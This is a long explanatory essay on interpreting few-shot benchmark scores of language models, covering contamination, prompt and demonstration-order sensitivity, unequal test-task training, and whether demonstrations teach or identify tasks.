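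Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from early versions of GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and open models such as LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. For each model, they separated the datasets released before its training data was collected from those released afterwards, which gave 136 older model-dataset pairs and 56 newer ones. For each pair, they checked whether the model did better than the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer.

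By a count of the few-shot scores in their appendix, models beat this baseline in 91 of the 136 older pairs (about two thirds) but in only 12 of the 56 newer ones (about a fifth). The difference was statistically significant, and Li and Flanigan found one in zero-shot scores too. When they asked the models to produce training examples for each task, a model could do so in five of the newer pairs, which suggests that its training data included the task after all. In the remaining 51, only one model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, with or without demonstrations.

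Li and Flanigan found that the accuracy of fine-tuned models on these datasets showed no relation to release year, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that newer datasets are harder. They had also left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as school arithmetic. They found some direct traces of contamination too. The training data of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, contained eight examples of one sentiment task, on which Alpaca scored 14.6% better than LLaMA. But Alpaca also gained 24.2% on a task for which they found no examples, so such a gain is weak evidence by itself.

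Li and Flanigan counted how often each model exactly reproduced the queries in Spider, a test in which a model turns questions into database queries. They hadn't told the models the names of the tables, so a model that got the names right must have seen them before. Models that reproduced more queries also scored higher on the task, and the correlation was very strong. This may be because better models do better at both, though, and Li and Flanigan write that they could not determine how much contamination had contributed to the scores.

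Some of their few-shot scores may instead understate what the models can do. On one set of news sentences, where always giving the most common label scores 50.7%, an open model from the Fairseq project scored 0.1% and another, BLOOM, scored 2.9%. Guessing among the permitted labels would score far higher, so both models were probably writing something the scoring rule didn't accept. The original GPT-3 model scored 0.3% on film reviews without demonstrations and 91.7% with them. Some failures on newer datasets may therefore come from an unfamiliar answer format, and comparing old and new datasets can't separate this effect from contamination.

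What leaked into a model's training data matters a great deal when judging its ability. If the model memorised the test answers, it will do worse on new questions of the same kind, and its score is too high by any standard. If it trained on other examples of the task, it may do just as well on new questions, and someone who wants the task done need not care where the skill came from. The score is then too high only as a measure of how well the model learns from a few examples.

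### Before-and-after comparisons on newer models

The models in Li and Flanigan's study are at least three years old. More recent work has compared accuracy on material from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and the results are mixed.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the answer depends on how the tester writes the questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had a language model turn some of them into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers that appeared after their cutoff than on problems from earlier papers. The researchers also blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time accuracy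 fell after the cutoff, but only by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

They saw a similar effect with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do clearly worse on problems published after their training cutoffs, but this clear decline disappeared when a language model reworded the problems and kept the same solutions.

This doesn't show that the models were free of contamination. OLMo 2's developers publish its training data, so Zhang and colleagues could choose 40 papers that were certainly in it. They then used a statistical method to estimate which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of rewritten questions. Rewording seems to make memorised text much less useful, so a test made of reworded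 questions may show no drop even when the model was trained on every source. Zhang and colleagues can't fully explain why accuracy rose after the cutoff, but they suggest that recent papers may yield easier questions.

Two evaluations from autumn 2026 include the newest models and find no clear sign of inflation. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, reports that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources published after their cutoffs as on other questions. This is weak evidence about the most recent models, since GPT-5.4 had only three such questions. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests AI agents on game programming, compared 46 tasks released in October 2025 with 38 released in April 2026. If leaks were raising scores, newer models should have improved more on the older tasks. The extra improvement was 2.9 points for GPT models and 0.7 for Claude models, but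 it was negative for GLM and Gemini models, and all of these differences were within the uncertainty. The comparison is also uneven, because only the later tasks have published solutions.

None of these studies repeats Li and Flanigan's few-shot comparison on current models, so the size of the effect in that older comparison is a poor guide to the few-shot scores developers publish in 2026. Still, it seems safe to say that current post-trained models are rarely new to the tasks in a standard benchmark, because post-training covers so many kinds of request.

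### Fixed prompts and fresh questions

People who read few-shot scores as lower bounds can accept nearly all of this. Their argument applies only when the prompt wasn't chosen on the test questions and the model hadn't memorised the answers, so a prompt tuned on separate examples still gives a valid lower bound. Perez and colleagues showed that a user with five examples may not find such a prompt, but that reflects the user's situation more than the model's ability.

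Testers can avoid this inflation by fixing one prompt in advance and running it once on fresh questions. In the coin-flipping example, the winning prompt would average 50% on a hundred new questions, however many other prompts it had outscored. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered, counting all labelled examples used for any decision, and going straight to the final test, ideally only once.

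*RAFT* (2021) put much of this into practice in a benchmark of 11 classification tasks with practical uses. Each task has 50 labelled examples, no separate set for tuning, and a test set whose answers are not public. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports scores of 62.7% for GPT-3, 73.5% for people and 75.8% for the paper's own fine-tuning method.

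Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, used RAFT to answer Perez and colleagues. Their method, PET, avoids choosing a single prompt. It fine-tunes a separate model for each of several wordings, has these models label additional unlabelled texts, and trains a final model on those labels. In their experiments with 10 and 100 labelled examples, PET beat even the best single wording, and adding nonsense wordings barely hurt its performance. On RAFT, it came close to the scores of non-expert humans on 7 of the 11 tasks. High scores are evidently possible without hidden tuning data. But PET changes the model's weights, so its success doesn't show that an untuned prompt would have worked as well for GPT-3 as a tuned one.

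It is harder to guarantee that a model has not seen the questions than to keep the prompt fixed. Li and Flanigan describe a dataset of statements about interest-rate policy that came out after the GPT-3 models' training cutoff, yet later versions did notably well on it. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 on it before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI may have used the data from those tests in later training. A release date after the cutoff does not ensure that questions are new to a model if they were already sent to the developer's servers.

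A fixed prompt also has a drawback, since nobody has checked whether it suits the model. In Perez and colleagues' results, an average wording scored roughly 6 to 12 points below the best one, though some of that gap is luck. A tester who takes every precaution against inflation will usually publish a score further below what the model could do with a better prompt than a less careful tester would.

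## The case for using few-shot scores only to compare models

If a fixed prompt lowers every model's score by about the same number of points, the ranking of the models is still correct. Some people therefore use few-shot scores only to rank models.

To see what this requires, write $g$ for the gap between a model's best elicited score and its few-shot score, so that $F = E - g$. For two models A and B,

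$$F_A - F_B = (E_A - E_B) - (g_A - g_B)$$

Suppose model A can reach 85% and model B can reach 80%. If the few-shot format lowers both scores by ten points, A correctly leads by 75 to 70. If it lowers A's score by ten points and B's by only three, B leads by 77 to 75. Few-shot scores can fall far below what the models can reach and still rank them correctly, as long as the gaps are similar. But testers rarely know what the models can reach, so they usually can't check whether the gaps are similar.

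### Holding the tester's skill fixed

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, Nostalgebraist (2021) argued that prompting "vastly" underestimates what a language model knows how to do. Many of the texts a model learns from were written by ignorant or careless people, so much of its training consists of learning to reproduce their mistakes where they would make them. The post recommends training the model on the task instead, much as a researcher puts food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can get through it. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its few-shot scores suggested or the extra size had helped very little, and those scores couldn't show which.

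A reader who replied to the post defended few-shot prompts, arguing that demonstrations take little cleverness to write and so keep the amount of "cajoling" roughly fixed. The reader agreed that anyone who only wants to show that a model can do something should tune the prompt as much as they like. The comment was mainly about comparing one ability with another, but the argument applies equally well to comparing models.

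Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) chose few-shot prompts for *CME-SpectrumBench* so that scores would depend on the model and not on the evaluator's skill. The benchmark has 190 questions on measurements from condensed-matter physics. In nearly all of them, the model sees three example datasets with the answers and then has to find the same quantity in a fourth. When some of the models were also allowed to write and run code, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, while Qwen3 hardly changed. The plain few-shot format had evidently understated the Claude models' abilities more than Qwen3's.

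Nostalgebraist saw a similar problem with comparing models of different sizes. Larger models are also better at guessing from the prompt what the task is, so people who see scores rise with size tend to overestimate how much the models have improved at the task itself.

One of the post's examples is an OpenAI graph with a caption claiming that models with 100 million parameters think every US president is George Washington. Nostalgebraist gave small GPT-2 models a plain list of presidents with their dates and checked which names the models gave the highest probability at each point. The right name was often among the top ten. Ranking the right name in the top ten is much easier than giving it as the answer, so the result doesn't show that the small models had learned the order of the presidents. It does suggest that the question-and-answer format failed to elicit some of what they had learned.

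### The order of the demonstrations

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then had it label new ones. Changing only the order of the four reviews could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

Much of this came from a preference for certain labels. The model tended to repeat the label that was most common in the prompt, and it had an even stronger tendency to repeat the last one. After three positive reviews and one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. To measure this preference, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A". After one pair of demonstrations, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, although an empty review should get 50%. They then divided the probability $p_i$ of each label by its probability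 for the empty review:

$$q_i \propto \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{N/A}}}$$

With this correction, a review that the model had rated 60% positive drops to 48%, and its label changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, so the models could tell the reviews apart much better than their uncorrected scores suggested.

The order of the demonstrations in a prompt can change how models rank, because an order that helps one model may not help another. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The orders that worked well for the largest GPT-3 were almost unrelated to those that worked well for the 2.7-billion-parameter version, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (identical rankings would give 1).

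One order of the examples gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. A tester who happened to use that order would have reported a 37-point lead for the larger model. But averaged over 120 prompts on film reviews, the smaller model scored higher, 74.5% to 66.8%. Lu and colleagues also tried Zhao's correction, which raised accuracy, but the results still varied widely between orders.

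These models are old, but *Order Matters* (2025) reports that the order of demonstrations still has a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

### Whether rankings still change

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open models from the Llama and Qwen families on eight benchmarks. They changed the prompts in ways that left the right answer the same, such as adding typos, rewording the text, or putting stray characters at the beginning or end. A single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

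Some changes affected the models fairly evenly. On six multiple-choice benchmarks without demonstrations, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered every model's score by an average of 6.5 to 9.4 points. Stray characters lowered GPT-5's score by only 0.8 points but the smallest Llama model's by 21.6. A comparison between those two models could therefore depend heavily on a detail that most testers wouldn't think to report.

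The 63% figure needs some caution, since a swap between two nearly tied models also changes a ranking. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from random variation in the answers. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its results might have been steadier with more reasoning.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares the effect of the prompt with the differences between models. Across its prompts, a typical model's overall score varied by 0.034, while the best and worst of the 15 models were 0.242 apart. The strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones whichever prompt the testers used. But some models moved by as many as seven places, because scores in the middle of the table were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model past several others. On this evidence, testers can use a fixed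 prompt to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank models that are only 0.01 or 0.02 apart.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Testers don't always hold the procedure fixed. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, gave Gemini Ultra a score of 90.04% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. The report compared this score with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4%.

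GPT-4 had got its 86.4% with five demonstrations. Gemini Ultra had written 32 chains of thought (reasoning steps before an answer) for each question. If enough of the 32 agreed, their answer counted. If not, the model's direct answer counted instead. Google had also run GPT-4 this way, and its results table includes both like-for-like comparisons:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
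| Five demonstrations | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points on MMLU with five demonstrations, and Gemini Ultra leads by the same margin with 32 chains of thought. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance in which questions were included. The lead changed because the longer procedure added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's. Both comparisons are fair, and they gave people reason to prefer Gemini Ultra if they could run 32 attempts at every question and GPT-4 if they wanted a quick answer. Comparing Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4% helped neither group, because only Gemini Ultra's score used 32 chains of thought.

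In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) independently compared models using the same prompts for each. Gemini Ultra wasn't yet public, so they tested the smaller Gemini Pro. Google had reported five-shot scores of 71.8% for Gemini Pro and 70% for GPT-3.5. Akter and colleagues got the reverse order, with 65.2% for Gemini Pro and 67.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They attribute their lower scores to differences in the prompts.

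Even identical prompts may have favored some models over others. Akter and colleagues took the first character of each reply as the answer, and Gemini Pro chose option D far more often than the other options. They suggest Gemini Pro may have had less training on multiple-choice questions.

Leaderboards can mix procedures too. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models on a leaderboard that lets developers supply their own prompts. These models turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. One model rose from fifth place to third when it got its best prompt and five others kept their defaults. A developer could cause such a shift just by reporting the prompt that worked best.

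### Unequal practice

With ten demonstrations on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Google then fine-tuned Gemini Ultra for a hundred more steps on web text related to the benchmark's training set. This small amount of training was enough to put Gemini Ultra ahead, with 96.0% against GPT-4's 92.3% when each model was given one demonstration.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer material. They treat this as distinct from leaking the test questions, and as acceptable or at least unavoidable. They are concerned that some models get much more of this training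 than others.

They tested the models with five demonstrations on MMLU and GSM8K and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare old and new models fairly, they controlled for compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model's initial training. They fitted this equation to the scores:

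$$y = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $c_e$ is the point where accuracy begins to rise above chance, $\alpha$ is how fast it rises from there, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

They then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material and tested them again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems.

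| Test | Newer models' lead before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The older models then scored only half a point below the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the older models on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, leads similar to those of the newer models. The difference disappeared once the originals were trained on the same material.

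Another experiment suggests that the newer models had been practising multiple-choice questions with lettered options. On HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, they had no significant lead in the usual cloze format, which has no lettered options. When the researchers listed the options with letters, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, switching from letters to the cloze format shrank their lead to less than a point. The newer models were mostly better at answering lettered questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

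The newer models' higher scores are still a good guide for anyone who wants a model to answer lettered multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning. The result also applies only at equal compute, so a newer model trained with more compute could still be better after all the models had been fine-tuned on the task. The base models are from 2024 or earlier, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

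A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), gives models practice through reinforcement learning, without a separate training set. Before practice, the models ranked considerably differently on GSM8K than on MathQA, another mathematics test. After practice, the two rankings agreed much better, as one would expect if unequal familiarity with the tests had distorted the earlier rankings.

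### When the comparison is fair

Few-shot scores are most trustworthy for comparing versions of one model that had nearly the same training, such as when a developer tests whether a small change to the training data helped. The gap between score and ability is then likely to be similar for each version. For models from different developers, a tester should at least use the same procedure for all of them, repeat it with several prompt formats and example orders, and disregard any lead smaller than the resulting variation. These steps don't correct for unequal practice on similar tests, or for the possibility that the few-shot format itself handicaps post-trained models.

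Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The remedy is possible only if the tester can fine-tune all the models, and the test then measures how good the models would be after training rather than how good they are now.

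Performance after the same practice is the right thing to measure for someone choosing a base model to fine-tune. On few-shot scores, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. After the same practice, all three families performed about equally well for the compute used to train them.

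## Whether demonstrations teach a task or identify it

Someone who wants a letter translated into French usually just asks a chat product to do it, without giving example translations. If demonstrations only show the model which familiar task is meant, a clear request can do that too, and the user loses nothing by leaving them out. But if the model learns the task from the demonstrations, users who give none will get worse results than the few-shot score suggests.

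How people interpret few-shot scores depends partly on whether they think demonstrations teach a task or identify it. Reynolds and McDonell thought demonstrations mostly identify the task, so they expected better prompts to bring out more ability. Someone who thinks the scores are too high for ordinary use can reply that the tester gave the model information that users don't. The question also matters for rankings, because a model that learns well from demonstrations may beat one that follows instructions better. A user who only writes instructions would then choose the wrong model by following the ranking.

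### Identification as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the idea of identification into mathematical form. They assume that every document in the training data has a hidden "concept" that governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for example, a nationality often follows the name, and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A few-shot prompt is an odd document because it jumps between unrelated examples, but its examples also share a concept, which is the task.

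An ideal predictor doesn't commit itself to a single task. It averages the predictions it would make under each possible task $\theta$, weighted by how probable that task is given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt}) \; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

(Xie and colleagues use an integral because their concepts can vary continuously.) By Bayes' theorem, each task's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that task.

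Suppose a prompt lists countries, each followed by a city, and only two tasks are possible: naming the capital or naming the largest city. Before any demonstrations, the model gives capitals a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Real lists contain mistakes, so suppose that where the two cities differ, a list of capitals names the capital 80% of the time and a list of largest cities names it 20% of the time. Each demonstration that names the capital of such a country then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The prompt ends with Australia, whose capital is Canberra and whose largest city is Sydney.

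| Latest demonstration | Odds of capitals to largest cities | Probability that the task is capitals | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% | 26% |
| Turkey: Ankara | 4 to 9 | 31% | 38% |
| Canada: Ottawa | 16 to 9 | 64% | 58% |
| Brazil: Brasília | 64 to 9 | 88% | 73% |

The last figure is 0.877 × 0.8 + 0.123 × 0.2. The probability of the right answer has nearly tripled, although no demonstration mentions Australia and the model already contained the facts about both cities. A heading could have had the same effect without any demonstrations. If the words "Capital cities" are 64 times as probable above a list of capitals as above a list of largest cities, they move the odds to 64 to 9.

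With many possible tasks, the weight of a wrong task $\theta$ relative to the right one $\theta^*$ changes by a factor of $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$ after $n$ demonstrations $S_n$ and a question $x$, where

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}$$

In the city example, each demonstration contributes $-\log 4$. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value for every wrong task, the weights of the wrong tasks shrink exponentially. The hard part of the proof is handling the unnatural jumps between examples, which distort these probabilities. Xie and colleagues show that the weight still concentrates on the right task in the limit if each example carries more information about the task than the jumps add in error.

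The proof assumes that the task in the prompt belongs to the family of concepts behind the training data, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn a task from outside that family. It also assumes that the text comes from hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical generators whose output is very unlike human writing. Xie and colleagues trained small models on such artificial text, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In some settings these models did better with no demonstrations than with a few, much as GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none.

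### Wrong labels in the demonstrations

If demonstrations only identify the task, wrong answers in them should hardly matter. A list of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" is recognisable as sentiment classification even when half the labels are wrong.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts containing 16 correctly labeled demonstrations with prompts whose labels were picked at random. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, and scored each in two ways. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of them. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all models by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

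Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the demonstrations didn't pair inputs with labels, the model scored about the same as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the kind of input text, the possible labels and the format, and that the model has already learned in training which label suits which input. They suspected that instructions play largely the same role, but they didn't test this.

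Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid large differences between datasets. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. In their own set-up, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels they made wrong, so making every label wrong would lower it by about 31 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero on some datasets to 0.815 on one about hate speech. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, scores on hate speech differed by up to 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels.

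Part of this disagreement comes from the scoring. Many of Min and colleagues' results use the "channel" method, which compares how probable the input is after each label. Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues also measured plain accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues used a score that gives rare labels more weight. On a dataset where one label is far more common than the others, repeating the prompt's most common label can raise accuracy a lot, so some of the 80 points may reflect copying.

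The more damaging finding for the identification view is that the datasets on which wrong labels did little harm were often those where the model scored near chance even with correct labels. Wrong labels could not lower those scores much. A small drop can therefore mean that the model already knew the task, or that it neither knew the task nor learned it from the demonstrations.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

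Random labels in a two-choice task carry no information about which label goes with which input, while flipped labels carry false information that a model can follow only by going against what it learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested flipped labels on six two-choice tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label. Wei and colleagues marked the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations would score below 50%.

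When all the labels in the demonstrations were flipped, small models mostly stayed at or above chance, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given it 9.7%, so it mostly followed the demonstrations. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but none of the Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models with further training on instructions, fell below chance. Post-training doesn't always keep models from falling below chance, since OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions.

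Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, so that "foo" stood for negative and "bar" for positive. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. Extra training on instructions helped with these labels, and the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat its PaLM counterpart by 9.6 points. Instruction training seems to have made these models better at learning new labels and more likely to keep the usual meanings of old ones.

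Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured two abilities separately by changing the prompt. Task recognition means working out which known task the prompt contains, and they measured it with random labels. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. To measure that, they removed every hint about the task from the prompt and used numbers as labels, with a new assignment for each question. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets.

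Recognition hardly improved with model size or with more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by around 10 points with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Learning improved with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well when arbitrary numbers replaced the proper labels, while small models gained little however many demonstrations they got. Learning was weaker on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

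These results come from models that date from 2023 or earlier, but the pattern partly recurs in a more recent test of small open models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters an instruction and up to eight demonstrations. With correct labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly. With flipped labels it scored 47.4%, close to chance, so the demonstrations disrupted its answers but did not get it to consistently follow the flipped labels. The paper also reports that models overrode the usual meaning of the labels in zero cases, but this is true by definition, because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

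In one case from the same experiments, the instruction alone wasn't enough. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to decide whether two Quora questions were duplicates, it scored 40.6% with no demonstrations, 78.4% with eight correct ones and 71.6% with eight with flipped labels. About four fifths of the gain remained when every label was wrong, so most of it can't have come from learning which label went with which kind of pair. The demonstrations probably corrected how the model interpreted or used the labels. Nobody tried other instructions, so a better one might have done the same.

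### How the gain grows with more demonstrations

If models do something like Bayesian inference, the theory should predict how quickly demonstrations help. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for the probability $p_n$ that a model gives to the correct next example after $n$ demonstrations:

$$p_n = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

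Here $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of the right task and $\rho^-$ that of the alternatives. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of a correct example under each, and $K$ is how much the model gets out of one demonstration. The city example is the special case with $P^+ = 0.8$, $P^- = 0.2$, $\rho^+ = 0.1$, $\rho^- = 0.9$ and $K = 1$, for which the formula gives the Canberra column of the table.

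Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text like that used by Xie and colleagues. They fitted several curves to the first 5% of the data points and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian curve's typical error was 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for the next best, a power law. But when they fitted the curves to all the data, three non-Bayesian curves did slightly better. The artificial text also suits the Bayesian theory because it was designed as a mix of a few known sources.

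In their experiments with further training, modest fine-tuning greatly changed the small models' prior probabilities for the tasks but changed their knowledge of each task much less. If post-training does the same to large deployed models, it raises the prior probability of the tasks users want, so demonstrations help less. In the city example, raising the prior for capitals from 10% to 90% gives Canberra a probability of 74% with no demonstrations, slightly more than it had with three demonstrations and the 10% prior.

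Real models aren't ideal Bayesian learners. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, if the learner draws another example from its own predictions and adds it to the prompt, its new prediction must on average equal the old one. Reordering demonstrations also has large effects on real models, whereas an ideal learner would draw the same conclusion from four independent film reviews in any order. Bayes' theorem is therefore useful as an approximation of what demonstrations do, but the exact percentages it gives deserve little trust.

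### Tasks that can't have been in training

Arbitrary labels leave the inputs in ordinary English, so a model may still recognise a film review and sort it by sentiment. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inputs instead in *ICL CIPHERS*. They replaced part of a model's vocabulary with other words of similar frequency, so that "love" might become "today". In the solvable version, each replaced word always had the same replacement, but in the unsolvable version the replacement changed at random every time the word appeared. Both versions replaced the same words, so a model should do better on the solvable one only if it picks up something about the replacements from the prompt.

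The table shows how far Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher on the solvable version.

| Test | Lead with 20 demonstrations | Lead with 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (positive or negative) | 7.6 points | 10.1 points |
| SST-2 film reviews (positive or negative) | 4.8 points | 6.5 points |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 2.2 points | 0.8 points |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

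On the Amazon reviews with 50 demonstrations, the model scored 82.6% with the consistent code and 72.5% with the inconsistent one. The random code can't have been in the training data, so this is good evidence that the model learned something new from its prompt. The instruction-tuned version and a 70-billion-parameter version showed similar gaps. On HellaSwag, consistency raised the Qwen2.5 model's score by 9.5 points but lowered Gemma 2's by half a point, so the ability varies a lot between models.

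The model may have learned only something modest. It could sort reviews by noticing that "today" often appears in positive ones, without working out that it stands for "love". Fang and colleagues also chose demonstrations that contained the replaced words from the question wherever they could, which few users would think to do. The leads on the last two tests are small partly because fewer words were replaced, as few as a tenth of the vocabulary on WinoGrande.

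Demonstrations are only one way to put new information in a prompt. *CL-bench* (2026) gives models 500 realistic contexts containing knowledge that was not in their training data, then sets 1,899 tasks that require it. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original evaluation, solved 23.7% of them. Since models can't do these tasks from memory, the successes are further evidence of learning from the prompt. But the low score means that supplying the necessary information doesn't ensure a model will use it correctly.

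### What users lose without demonstrations

Recognising a task and learning one are harder to separate than the experiments suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches the pattern in the prompt to something from its training. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) that researchers trained from scratch on linear functions. Given examples of a linear function it had never seen, such a network predicted new values about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. Picking one function out of infinitely many fits the Bayesian formula for identification, but a statistician would call it learning. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026)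 finds separate circuits for different ways of learning from context, including one for task recognition. Such evidence from inside models may eventually distinguish recognition from learning better than label experiments can.

Whether an instruction can replace the demonstrations matters more to a user. Models have met translation, ordinary sentiment classification, summaries and exam questions many times in training, under their common names, so demonstrations of these tasks mostly show the model which task to do and what format to use. A user who asks clearly should get most of the ability that a few-shot test measured, and the weak zero-shot scores of older models are a poor guide to that user's results. But the duplicate questions from Quora show that a model may still use the labels badly when the instruction seems clear to a person.

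Demonstrations add more when the right answer depends on a convention that isn't in the training data. A company may sort complaints into categories called A, B and C, or use "urgent" only for problems that stop a customer's work. A few-shot score on such a task overstates what the model will do for an employee who just asks it to sort the complaints. The employee can often match that score without examples by writing the convention down. The foo/bar task becomes ordinary sentiment classification once someone explains that "foo" means negative.

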